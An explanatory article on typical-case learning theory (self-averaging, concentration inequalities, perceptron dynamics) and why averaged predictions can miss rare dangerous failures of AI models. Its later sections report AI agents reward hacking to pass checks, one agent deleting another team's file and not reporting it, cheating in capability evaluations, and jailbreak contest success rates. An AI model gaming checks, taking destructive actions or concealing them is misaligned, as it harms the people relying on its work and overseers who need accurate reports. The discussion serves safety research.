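# Typical-case learning theory and rare dangerous behaviour in AI models

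## What do self-averaging and concentration mean in learning theory?

Typical-case learning theory is the part of machine-learning theory that predicts how large neural networks behave for almost every random choice of training data and starting weights. Physicists began it in the 1980s with methods from the study of disordered magnets. It usually produces a curve, such as test error against the number of training examples, or loss against network size. Much AI safety research concerns behaviour that such curves average away. For example, a language model might refuse a dangerous request almost every time but comply once in a hundred thousand tries. How much a theory of averages can help with such failures depends on what it averages and over which sources of randomness.

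### Why large systems are predictable

A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, far too many to track, but we don't need to track them to work out the pressure. Pressure is a sum of an enormous number of small, nearly independent pushes, and the relative fluctuation of such a sum shrinks like one over the square root of the number of terms. For a litre of air, it is less than one part in a hundred billion. Horner and Kühn (1996, *Neural Networks*), in their review of the physics approach, add that most properties of the individual elements barely matter to the collective behaviour, so a crude model can reproduce some aspects of it with extreme accuracy. They also say that part of the modeller's job is to find out which questions such a model cannot treat.

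A neural network, unlike a gas, contains disorder, meaning randomness that is fixed before the system runs. The standard example in physics is a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths. In learning, the disorder is the training set and the initial weights. Two networks with the same architecture trained on different samples will end up with different weights everywhere, and theorists look for what the networks still share. To find it, they take the large-system limit (the "thermodynamic limit" in physics), letting the size N go to infinity, often while holding fixed a ratio such as the number of examples per weight. They then try to describe the system with a few summary numbers, called order parameters.

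A quantity X that depends on the disorder is self-averaging if its relative variance, which is its variance across random instances divided by the square of its mean, goes to zero as N grows. The value of X in a single large instance is then typically close to its average over all instances. The same system can have both self-averaging and non-self-averaging quantities. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (Gabrié, 2019) gives the example of a spin glass in which every spin interacts with every other. The free energy per spin, from which the bulk properties follow, is self-averaging, but the correlation between two particular spins is not, because it depends on the particular couplings.

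### Concentration puts a number on it

Self-averaging describes a limit, and gives no probability for a network of any actual size. For that one needs a concentration inequality, an explicit bound on the chance that a function of many random variables lands far from its mean. The best known is Hoeffding's. For n independent variables between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses its expected value by t or more is at most

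2 exp(−2nt²).

Suppose an evaluator runs a finished network on 10,000 independent test inputs and scores each with a loss between 0 and 1. The chance that the average loss is off by more than 0.02 is at most 2 exp(−8), or about 0.0007. With 40,000 inputs, the bound drops to 2 exp(−32), or around 10⁻¹⁴. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a much weaker bound of about 0.06 for 10,000 inputs.

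The bound requires the losses to be independent. This rules out the training loss, because weights fitted to 10,000 examples depend on all of them. The bound also requires that no single loss can move the average by more than 1/10,000. McDiarmid's inequality extends the bound to any function of independent variables that no single variable can change much. Theorists can apply it to the training data if they can show that swapping one example changes the trained network only slightly. The margin t is absolute, so an error of 0.02 is small beside a loss of 0.3 but too large to be useful for estimating a failure rate of one in a million.

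### A perceptron worked through

The simplest learning problem where one can calculate all of this involves two perceptrons. A perceptron is a single artificial neuron: it multiplies N inputs by N weights, adds the products and outputs the sign, +1 or −1. A "teacher" with fixed weights B, a vector of length 1, labels random inputs. A "student" with weights w has to match the teacher from the labelled examples alone. Reents and Urbanczik (1998), in *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*, work through the classic perceptron rule, under which the student meets each input once and changes its weights only after a mistake:

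w → w + (η/N) s ξ after a wrong answer; w stays as it is after a right one.

Here ξ is the input, s is the teacher's label and η is the learning rate.

The student's performance depends on only two order parameters, even if it has a million weights. These are its overlap with the teacher, r = B·w, and its squared length, q = w·w. The ratio r/√q is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. Each perceptron divides the input space with a plane through the origin, and student and teacher disagree exactly on the inputs that lie between their planes. The generalisation error, which is the probability of a mistake on a random input, is therefore the angle divided by π.

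Each update is noisy, since the change in r and q depends on which input happened to come up. Let the components of every input be independent standard normal variables, and count time as t, the number of examples divided by N. One step changes r and q by an amount of order 1/N. Over tN steps the expected changes accumulate to something of order t, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave a remainder of order √(t/N). With a million weights and one example per weight, that remainder is around 0.001. As N goes to infinity it vanishes, and two ordinary differential equations replace the noisy process:

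dr/dt = η (1 − r/√q) / √(2π)

dq/dt = 2η (r − √q) / √(2π) + η² arccos(r/√q) / π

In the first equation, the overlap grows more slowly as the angle shrinks. In the second, the first term is negative because correcting a mistake pulls the student's weights against their own direction. The other term is η² times the error rate, because every mistake adds the squared length of one update. Neither equation contains random quantities or individual weights.

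All of this depends on replacing the actual values of r and q with their averages. Reents and Urbanczik call this substitution customary and give conditions under which it can be proved valid, though not every learning process meets them. Mace and Coolen, in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, justify the loss of detail by comparison with a bucket of water, where the coordinates of each molecule are of no interest. In their simulations of the perceptron rule, the random fluctuations in r/√q shrink as N grows. The substitution is still in common use. *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020) relies on it to turn averaged equations into deterministic ones for the order parameters.

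The resulting predictions are precise and sometimes surprising. Mace and Coolen compare the perceptron rule with the Hebbian rule, which updates on every example, even those already classified correctly. At a constant learning rate, the Hebbian error eventually falls as t^(−1/2) and the perceptron error only as t^(−1/3). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples under the Hebbian rule and eight times as many under the perceptron rule, even though the perceptron rule looks more sensible. Their simulations agreed with the theory.

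### Three draws, three meanings of "typical"

Chance affects a language model's behaviour at three points. The training draw is the random selection of the data and the initial weights. The input draw is the prompt a user happens to send. The output draw is the reply, which is random because the software samples each piece of text from probabilities the model computes.

A property is typical if it holds with probability close to 1 under a stated distribution, so the term is meaningful only when we specify what is being drawn at random. A property is typical over the training draw if nearly every training run would produce a network that has it. A behaviour of a given trained network is typical over the input draw if it appears on nearly all prompts. A network's reply to a given prompt is typical over the output draw if resampling nearly always yields a reply of the same kind.

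The perceptron has no output draw, since the same input always gets the same answer, but the draws over training runs and over inputs are easy to confuse. Mace and Coolen use separate notation for averages over the training process and averages over inputs. The generalisation error is an average over inputs, and it self-averages in the sense that its value is nearly the same from one training run to the next. If theory predicts an error of 4%, then nearly every student gets 4% of inputs wrong, so a typical student makes mistakes that are atypical over the input draw.

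As N grows, the error rates of two students trained on separate, equally large sets of examples converge, but the students can still get mostly different inputs wrong. Suppose both learn by the Hebbian rule from about a hundred examples per weight, which brings each to an error of 4%. In a space of many dimensions, the parts of their weight vectors that deviate from the teacher's direction are almost exactly perpendicular to each other. It follows by trigonometry that each student gets wrong only about 29% of the inputs that the other gets wrong.

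### Quenched and annealed averages

A theorist can average over the disorder either before or after taking the logarithm of the partition function Z, a sum over all configurations of a system that gives low-energy ones the most weight. The logarithm of Z yields the free energy. For a quenched average, one computes log Z for each fixed random instance and then averages over instances. For an annealed average, one averages Z over instances first and then takes the logarithm.

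*Euclidean Correlations in Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Di Gioacchino, 2020) explains the difference between quenched and annealed calculations through optimisation, where the task is to find the option that minimises a given quantity. The quenched calculation corresponds to solving many instances and averaging their minimum values. The annealed calculation amounts to solving a single instance, which is generally not one of the original instances.

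The quenched and annealed averages can be far apart. Suppose Z equals 1 in 999 instances out of 1,000, and 1,000,000 in the remaining one. The quenched average of log Z is about 0.014, close to the value of zero that almost every instance has. The annealed version, the logarithm of the average of Z, is about 6.9, nearly all of it due to the one rare instance. In typical-case theory, the goal is to calculate the quenched value, and the annealed one is a convenient approximation that is sometimes badly wrong. Someone interested in the rare instance might find the annealed value more useful.

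### What worst-case theory covers

In the older mathematical tradition, learning theorists look for guarantees that hold for any data distribution and any function that training might select. Hoeffding's inequality gives a crude one. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings. Applying the inequality to each setting and adding up the failure probabilities shows that, with about 28 billion training examples, the training loss of every setting will very probably lie within 0.02 of its true average loss. That is 28,000 examples per weight, and real networks generalise from far fewer. Sharper bounds exist, but Gabrié judges that the traditional ones "appear overly pessimistic". Gabrié also names a limitation of the physics analyses, which have historically covered only simple architectures and synthetic data.

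The worst-case guarantee holds for every data distribution and every setting of the weights, but it bounds only the average loss over inputs. A network can therefore satisfy it and still fail on every prompt of some sufficiently rare kind, so the name "worst-case" can mislead readers concerned with safety.

In the theory of computation, the worst case is the single hardest instance. Di Gioacchino points out that such an instance may be so improbable that it contributes almost nothing to any typical quantity, which is a fair reason to study the typical case when practical problems do not resemble the hardest ones. Di Gioacchino also warns that even when every quantity of interest self-averages, one can construct rare instances in which those quantities take completely different values, and that dealing with them requires large deviation theory.

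### The programme in 2026

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) update the typical-case approach and propose calling it "learning mechanics". The work they collect is mainly meant to describe "coarse aggregate statistics" of learning, with accurate average-case predictions given priority over rigorous worst-case bounds. One of their main examples is the neural scaling law, in which the final test loss within a family of architectures follows a power law in computing power, data and network size. They observe that the quantities that follow laws most closely tend to be aggregates over many weights and samples, but that most aggregates follow no simple law.

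Their concrete goals include "rigorous foundations for AI safety work", less trial and error in setting up training runs, and better tools for designing datasets. They include safety because they think governments will probably have to regulate AI in some form and will struggle to regulate what nobody can clearly describe. A theory that identified the relevant variables would help with oversight and control. It could also give a firmer basis to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the internal workings of trained networks.

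This is a sensible case for better descriptions of models, but it doesn't connect coarse averages to rare failures. Simon and colleagues don't make that connection when they answer objections either. The closest objection is that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters. They reply that personality and goals belong to a "psychology" of models, the level of study farthest from their own. Their ten open directions range from solvable models of deep networks to why different networks learn similar representations, and none concerns rare outputs or the tail of any distribution. They want the theory to be explicit about its limits, and expect it to break down in "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". That seems to mean unusual networks. If so, the theory would not predict a one-in-a-million reply from an ordinary large model, and its stated exceptions would not cover one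 either.

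## Can a theory predict average behaviour exactly and still miss the danger?

A theory can predict a model's average loss accurately and still miss its worst failure, because a rare failure barely changes the average. Suppose a language model gives a disastrous reply to one query in 10 million, and each disastrous reply has a loss of 1,000, compared with about 1 for an ordinary reply. The disasters add 1,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.0001 to the average loss. A theory with an error of 0.001, which would be excellent by current standards, can't distinguish this model from one that never gives disastrous replies.

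The figure of 1,000 is also generous, because the loss in a language model's initial training measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text and has no term for harm. The Alignment Research Center argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that training for average performance can therefore fail to control the probability of very harmful events.

Ordinary testing doesn't help much. The chance that a million random queries include at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%. A test that does include a disaster will probably include only one, which raises the measured average by 0.001, ten times what disasters contribute to the true average. A released model that answers a billion queries a day will produce about 100 disasters daily.

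### What a clean test proves

After n independent tests with no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that fails with probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The "95%" means that if the failure rate were above this bound, the model would pass every test less than 5% of the time.

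A million clean tests therefore give a bound of 3 in a million, which is thirty times the failure rate in the example and would allow 3,000 disasters a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million takes 30 million clean tests, and a model that fails once in 10 million queries has only a 5% chance of passing them all. A model has to be much safer than the bound to pass reliably.

From the same million clean tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of about 0.0012, some 400 times weaker than the rule of three, because it has to cover failure rates near one half, where counts fluctuate most. The rule of three uses the fact that the count was zero. Importance sampling can sometimes do better than both by deliberately making failures common and then correcting for this in the estimate.

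The rule also requires someone to recognise every failure and test queries that resemble the real ones. Independence can fail too when agents see each other's work. In networks of 256 AI agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

### A failure probability is an average too

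A physicist could reasonably object that the probability of failure is itself an average. It is the mean of a score that is 1 when the model fails on a query and 0 when it doesn't, and this mean can be self-averaging. The perceptron's generalisation error is a mean of this kind, and the theory predicts it well.

The reply holds even for very small probabilities, at least in simple models. For a perceptron that learns by the Hebbian rule from normally distributed inputs, the error rate after t examples per weight is

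arctan(√(π/2t)) / π.

The student would need about 16 trillion examples per weight to reach an error rate of one in 10 million. That experiment is impractical, but the formula still works at that scale. The student's deviation from the teacher's direction has a million nearly independent components, so its length varies by less than 0.1% between training runs. The error rate varies by about the same proportion, so typical-case theory predicts even this rare failure's rate to three significant figures.

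A theory can usefully estimate the probability of a rare behaviour if its uncertainty shrinks along with that probability, but most approximations don't have this property. Suppose the remainder is of order 1/√N, where N is the number of weights. For a million weights it is about 0.001, which hardly matters to a predicted error rate of 4% but is 10,000 times as large as a rate of one in 10 million. A network would need about 10¹⁶ weights to bring the remainder down to a tenth of that rate.

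An approximation can be excellent overall and still fail in the tail. The number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses closely follows a normal curve, which can replace the exact distribution for most purposes. The true probability of 100 heads is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, but the normal curve with the same mean and spread gives about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. The absolute error is negligible, yet the estimate is about 10 million times too high.

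The same thing happens in language models. Hilton, in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on joint work with researchers from the Alignment Research Center, describes an attempt to estimate how often a small model would pick a given rare word as its most likely next one. The team first fitted a normal distribution to the scores that the model assigns to its options. The fit followed the bulk of the distribution but missed the tails, where the rare events were. To compare methods, they used a measure of error suited to tiny probabilities, the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

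p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty depends only on p/q, the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of about 6.7 whether the true probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Under ordinary squared error, someone who guessed zero for every one-in-a-billion event would get an almost perfect score.

Relative error matters across training runs as well. If the failure rate averaged over all possible runs is one in 10 million, every network might have that rate, or 999 networks in 1,000 might never fail while the remaining one fails once in 10,000 queries. In the second case, the relative variance, which is the quantity used to define self-averaging, is 999, even though the standard deviation between runs is small enough (about 0.000003) to suggest excellent concentration. A developer who trains one network and relies on the average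 will then almost certainly overestimate the risk slightly, but has a one in 1,000 chance of underestimating it a thousandfold.

The order of limits also matters. Theorists usually let the system size N go to infinity while holding everything else fixed, including the number of queries. Suppose the failure probability is exp(−N/50). For any fixed number of queries, the expected number of failures goes to zero as N grows, but for any fixed N, a failure becomes certain as the number of queries grows. A company with one finite model and a billion daily queries can't work out how many failures to expect from either limit. At N = 1,000, it should expect about two a day. If the probability were exp(−N/100), it would also go to zero as N grows, but the company should expect about 45,000 failures a day. The company therefore needs to know the exponent, which a proof that the probability goes to zero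 doesn't provide.

### Rare does not mean remote

So far we have assumed that queries are drawn at random. But some users search for failures deliberately, and in high dimensions almost every ordinary input can be close to one that causes a failure, even when such failures are very rare.

Suppose an input has 150,528 components, the number of values in a 224-by-224 colour image, and each is an independent standard normal variable. The input's length is then about 388. Suppose also that a model fails whenever the input's component along one particular direction exceeds 5.2, which has a probability of one in 10 million. A typical input has a component near zero in that direction, so an attacker who can work out the direction can cause a failure by shifting the input by about 5 along it, little more than 1% of the input's length. A shift of the same size in a random direction would typically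 change that component by only about 0.01, so random probing around the input would not find the failure.

This is an example of concentration of measure, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) defines as a property of some probability distributions, especially high-dimensional ones, in which most of the probability lies close to every large enough set. The distance from a random input to the nearest failure depends on many components, none of which can change it much, so it nearly always stays close to a typical value. Averages are predictable for the same reason. At the failures themselves, the distance is zero. If failures have a probability of one in 10 million and the inputs are normal as above, the typical distance is therefore at most 5.2 units, however many dimensions there are.

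In 2018 several groups proposed this as an explanation for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem in which the data lie on two concentric spheres. They proved that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error has an upper limit that depends only on the error rate. For a given error rate, this distance is greatest when the errors form a single round cap. They then followed three networks through training, estimating each one's error rate from a million random points and searching for the nearest error from 100 starting points. Some networks came so close to the theoretical maximum that measurement noise put them slightly above it.

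If a network is already near the optimum, the only way to increase the average distance to the nearest error is to make fewer errors, and the distance grows slowly as the error rate falls. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, if the errors fill a cap covering 1% of the surface, a random point is on average about 0.10 from the nearest error. Cutting the error rate 100,000-fold, to one in 10 million, raises that distance to only about 0.23. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

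*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to images, treating each image as a point in a cube with pixel values between 0 and 1. One of its lemmas implies that 99% of the cube lies within a distance of about 3.0 of any set that fills one ten-millionth of the cube's volume. By comparison, two random points in the cube are about 158 apart when each image has 150,528 values.

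Their main theorems cover an easier target for the attacker. They take a class of images to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and count anything outside that half as a success. A random image from the class is then either already misclassified or within distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the class, compared with images spread evenly over the cube. At ε = 10, the size of the changes in the paper's example pictures, the guarantee is meaningful only if U is below about 10²⁷⁴. If every pixel value were confined to half its range, U would exceed 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so real classes are probably denser still, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

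Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and list other ways out, such as letting the classifier answer "don't know". They also tested whether high dimension itself makes classifiers easy to fool. Enlarging pictures of handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a block raises the dimension, but they proved that it doesn't change the best achievable robustness if the limit on the attacker's changes grows in proportion to the picture. They compared enlarged digits, with 3,136 pixels, to small colour photographs with 3,072 values. Classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool, even after training against attacks. They attribute at least part of the difference to the greater variety of the photographs.

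Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to measure the concentration of real datasets from samples by searching a chosen collection of sets for ones that expand slowly. They concluded that concentration of measure is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, and that the impossibility theorems shouldn't discourage people from looking for more robust ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, similarly says that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The early hope of a purely geometric explanation has not held up, but the geometry is still a good reason not to assume that a low failure rate means typical inputs are far from failures.

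It is less clear how much of this carries over to text, because a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens (words or word fragments) and can't be shifted slightly. The nearest equivalent to the size of a shift is the number of tokens an attacker must replace. Shafahi and colleagues give a bound of this kind for pixels, and the underlying inequality holds for any sequence of independent symbols. For 1,000 independent tokens and a set of failures with a probability of one in 10 million, 99% of prompts are within about 144 replacements of a failure. That is about one token in seven, too many for a subtle edit, and tokens in real text are far from independent.

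Evidence from people who attack language models is more direct. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to get models to break their rules. In the November 2026 round, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model. The estimated failure rate therefore depends heavily on who writes the prompts, and it is presumably much lower for ordinary users.

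### Computing the average under attack

Typical-case theory can handle some attacks directly. In the perceptron, for example, an attacker who can shift an input by up to a distance δ can change the student's answer exactly when the input lies within δ of the student's dividing plane. The adversarial error is the probability that some shift of at most δ makes the student contradict the teacher's label for the original input. For normally distributed inputs, this probability depends only on δ and the angle between student and teacher.

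The student from earlier, with an ordinary error of 4%, has an adversarial error of about 9% when δ = 0.1. A shift of that size is tiny compared with an input of a million components, which has a length of about 1,000. The adversarial error is nearly the same for every training run because the angle barely varies between runs. Some of these shifts also carry the input across the teacher's plane, which changes the right answer, whereas a small change to a photograph rarely alters what it shows. The adversarial error includes a worst case, since the attacker picks the most harmful shift for each input, but it is still a typical-case quantity because it averages over inputs.

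Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, do the harder calculation for students that train against an attacker. The geometry of the attacker's shifts can differ from that of the data. To take the quenched average, they use the replica method, a technique from physics that averages over several copies of the student that share one training set. The projections of a random input onto the teacher and the copies are jointly normal, so a few order parameters can replace all the weights in the calculation. These include the overlap between student and teacher and the overlap between two copies.

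So typical-case theory can help us understand robustness, but these results need a precise description of what the attacker may do, such as "any shift shorter than δ". Nobody has an equally precise description of the ways a person might reword a request for help with a weapon.

### Dangerous behaviour that is not rare

Some behaviour that worries safety researchers is common enough to measure with a few hundred runs. One example is reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to pass a check instead of doing the task. As of December 2026, Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from the same tests of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2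 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, cheating rates included 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

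At these rates the earlier difficulties mostly disappear. A theory that predicted cheating to within one percentage point would be useful for most of these models, and a developer could check it easily. The measurements are not yet that precise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, about the width expected from 140 independent runs. With 475 runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

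An average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4.0%, almost the same as a model that cheated occasionally in all of them. The first model would be much easier to predict and probably to fix. To distinguish the two, a theory of cheating would need to predict the rate for each kind of task as well as the overall mean.

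No existing scaling law predicts how often a model will behave dangerously. Test loss alone seems unlikely to predict this, since the rate ranges from 8.0% to 62.8% among models from a single developer, Google. A more plausible cause of the variation is differences in the later stages of training, when developers reward models for completing tasks. Theorists would have to find order parameters that capture those differences, but they could test candidates against rates that take only an afternoon to measure.

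## When does self-averaging itself fail?

All the perceptron results so far relied on replacing a random quantity with its average. This works only if the average describes what nearly every training run does. It can fail when a few extreme runs dominate the average, or when the runs split into groups and the average falls between them.

### Averages that rare instances dominate

The partition function Z is the standard example. In a large disordered system, ln Z is roughly a sum of many small contributions, so suppose it is normally distributed with variance 20. The mean of Z is then exp(20/2), or about 22,000, times its typical value (the median). Half of that mean comes from the roughly 4 instances in a million in which ln Z is more than 20, or about 4.5 standard deviations, above its centre. An average of Z over a thousand instances would therefore usually be less than half the true mean.

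This gets worse as the system grows. If each of N parts adds s² to the variance of ln Z, the relative variance of ln Z falls as 1/N, while that of Z is exp(Ns²) − 1, so only ln Z self-averages. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives this as the reason physicists average ln Z. According to *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, the annealed calculation may be correct at high temperatures, where the disorder hardly matters, but is normally wrong at low temperatures. The error need not shrink as the system grows. In an example from *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), almost every large system has a free energy of 2 per unit of size, but the annealed calculation gives 1.

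Failure rates could behave like Z. If a failure requires many things to go wrong together, its probability is a product of many factors, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum. If a model typically fails once in 10 million queries, and the natural logarithm of that rate varies between training runs with a variance of 5, the mean failure rate is 12 times the typical one, and about one run in 80 accounts for half of the mean. Nobody appears to have measured this variance for a language model.

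### When can self-averaging be proved?

Reents and Urbanczik proved their result for on-line learning, in which the network meets each example once. A vector J holds the state of the network, and each example changes J by an amount of order 1/N. The order parameters Q are quadratic functions of J, and their number must not grow with N. Let F be N times the change in Q from one example, and let G(Q) be the large-N limit of the average of F over inputs. With time t again equal to the number of examples divided by N, the predicted path solves dQ/dt = G(Q). The theorem has three conditions:

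- (a) Near the predicted path, |G(Q₁) − G(Q₀)| < C|Q₁ − Q₀| for some constant C.
- (b) The process starts within l(N) of the path, and near the path the average of F is within h(N) of G(Q), where l(N) and h(N) both go to zero as N grows.
- (c) The average of |F|² is below C²(|Q| + 1)² everywhere, even far from the path.

Condition (a) limits how fast a small deviation can grow, and (b) links the random process to the equation. Condition (c) limits how erratic a run can be once it has deviated from the equation. For the perceptron, (c) requires the inputs to have a finite fourth moment, which rules out some heavy-tailed inputs.

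Under these conditions, the mean squared distance between Q and the predicted path at time t is at most

4 (1/N + l(N)² + h(N)²) exp(4At),

where A does not depend on N. For any fixed t, the bound goes to zero as N grows, which proves self-averaging. It is much less useful for ruling out rare exceptions. The factor exp(4At) grows quickly with training time, and a bound on the variance yields only a weak bound on the tail. With a million weights, and even with l and h equal to zero, Chebyshev's inequality cannot push the share of runs that stray by more than 0.1 below 4 in 10,000. The true share may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show it.

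Reents and Urbanczik then extend the result to cases where (c) holds only near the path. They consider a modified process that freezes any run when it leaves the neighbourhood of the path. This process satisfies all three conditions, so the chance that a run leaves goes to zero as N grows. A run that never leaves is the same in both processes, so nearly every original run still follows the prediction when N is large. This is convergence in probability, which means that the share of runs outside any fixed margin of the prediction goes to zero, but there is no limit on what those few runs do.

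Their counterexample is a random walk that starts at J = 0 and moves by

J → J + (Q − 1) ξ / N,

where Q is the squared length of J and ξ has N independent standard normal components. The predicted path is Q = t/(1 + t), which creeps up towards 1 as the steps get shorter. Almost every run follows it when N is large. Above 1, however, the steps get longer as Q grows, and an enormous first step can put a run there. For N = 100, the chance that the first step takes Q above 201 is roughly exp(−1,000,000). From then on, the mean of (Q − 1)/N in such runs at least squares with every step. By t = 1, after 99 more steps, it exceeds exp(10²⁹), which overwhelms the tiny probability. The mean of Q over all runs therefore diverges as N grows, for any positive t. Q converges in probability but is not self-averaging.

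An error rate can't grow without limit like this, because it never exceeds 1. For any bounded quantity whose typical value stays away from zero, convergence in probability implies self-averaging. The difference between the two matters for unbounded quantities, such as the damage from an accident, and for failure rates so small that one exceptional run can dominate the mean.

Self-averaging can also fail without any rare runs. In a second counterexample, a student perceptron starts with zero weights. At each step it receives, with equal probability, either a random input or a fixed input that points along the teacher's weight vector. If the fixed input comes first, the student copies the teacher's direction and never makes another mistake. If a random input comes first, the student then classifies the fixed input correctly, so it never learns from it and improves only slowly. Half the runs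 therefore have zero error and the other half follow an ordinary learning curve, so the average describes neither group. The theorem doesn't apply because a student with zero weights makes no definite angle with the teacher, which violates (a). Reents and Urbanczik admit the example is contrived.

### Critical points and heavy tails

Physical systems lose self-averaging near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetisation. Away from that temperature, a large disordered sample behaves like many independent smaller ones, whose differences average out. *Random polymers and delocalization transitions* explains that correlations extend across the whole sample at the critical point, so it no longer divides into independent pieces.

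Wiseman and Domany (1998), in *Lack of Self Averaging and Finite Size Scaling in Critical Disordered Systems*, simulated three-dimensional magnets in which each site had a 20% chance of being empty. They generated 1,479 samples of the largest size, which had 262,144 sites. At the critical temperature, the relative variance across samples of the susceptibility, which measures the response to a weak magnetic field, levelled off at a constant as the samples grew. The main reason was that each finite sample has a slightly different transition temperature, so at any common temperature near the transition, some samples are above their own transition temperature and others are below it. When they measured each sample at its own transition temperature, the spread was about 70 times narrower, though it still didn't vanish.

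In *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems* (1995), Wiseman and Domany studied a two-dimensional model and found that the energy still self-averaged at the critical point, though more slowly than away from it, but the magnetisation and susceptibility did not. Relative fluctuations can even grow with system size near a transition, as they do in the random-field magnets studied in *Canonical equilibrium of mean-field O(n) models in the presence of random fields* (2025).

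Averaging can fail even for independent terms if their distribution has a heavy tail. If values have a probability density proportional to x^(−α) for large x, their mean is finite only for α above 2 and their variance only for α above 3. At α = 1.5, a sum of many such values is on average only about twice its largest term, however many terms it has. When α is between 2 and 3, the average of n values converges in probability to the true mean, but its variance is infinite for every n, so it fails the variance test for self-averaging. Heavy-tailed errors in a proxy reward, the measurable score that training maximises in place of the real goal, can cause similar problems.

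### Are the best-trained layers at the edge?

*A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) proposes that good training brings each layer of a network to the boundary of self-averaging. For a layer whose weight matrix W has N rows, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N measure how strongly the layer amplifies different directions of its input. In trained networks, the density of the largest eigenvalues often follows a power law, λ^(−α), and Martin reports that the strongest layers tend to have α near 2.

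The argument for that value starts by dividing the eigenvalues into bands, each covering a doubling in size. A band around λ contributes an amount proportional to λ^(2−α) to the average eigenvalue, so at α = 2 every band contributes equally. When α is below 2, the few largest eigenvalues dominate the average. Martin identifies this with a loss of self-averaging and with overfitting, in which a network fits its training data but does worse on new data.

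The supporting training experiments use small networks that classify handwritten digits. In one very long run, accuracy on new digits peaked after about a million steps and then fell, while accuracy on the training digits stayed perfect. As accuracy on new digits fell, abnormally large eigenvalues appeared and persisted even when the weights were randomly shuffled, and α later dropped below 2. Other results fit this pattern less well. With AdamW, a common training algorithm, α in the first layer fell below 2 early on, while accuracy was still rising. A correction that pushed the layers towards α = 2 left accuracy about the same or slightly lower, though in a preliminary test it rescued a badly overfitted network.

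It is still a conjecture that α = 2 marks the edge of self-averaging. Martin suggests checking whether the relative variance of a layer's average retained eigenvalue vanishes as the layer grows, but the digit classifiers all have a fixed size, so they can't show this. A wide spread of eigenvalues within one layer also doesn't imply that their average differs between training runs, since every run might produce the same spread. Martin acknowledges that the paper doesn't prove that training converges to this state or that the pattern is universal.

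The theory is also about overfitting, which concerns average accuracy on new data, and not about dangerous behaviour. Under the theory, a language model with α = 2 in every layer could comply with one harmful request in 10 million or with one in ten.

### Training the same model again

The most direct check on self-averaging is to repeat the training with a new random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, did this with up to 250 seeds for each network size. In one task, small transformers (the type of network behind language models) learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that hadn't.

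As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who trains one network of each size may therefore see an ability appear suddenly, at a size that depends on the random seed. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error instead of all-or-nothing scoring, to which some researchers attribute such jumps.

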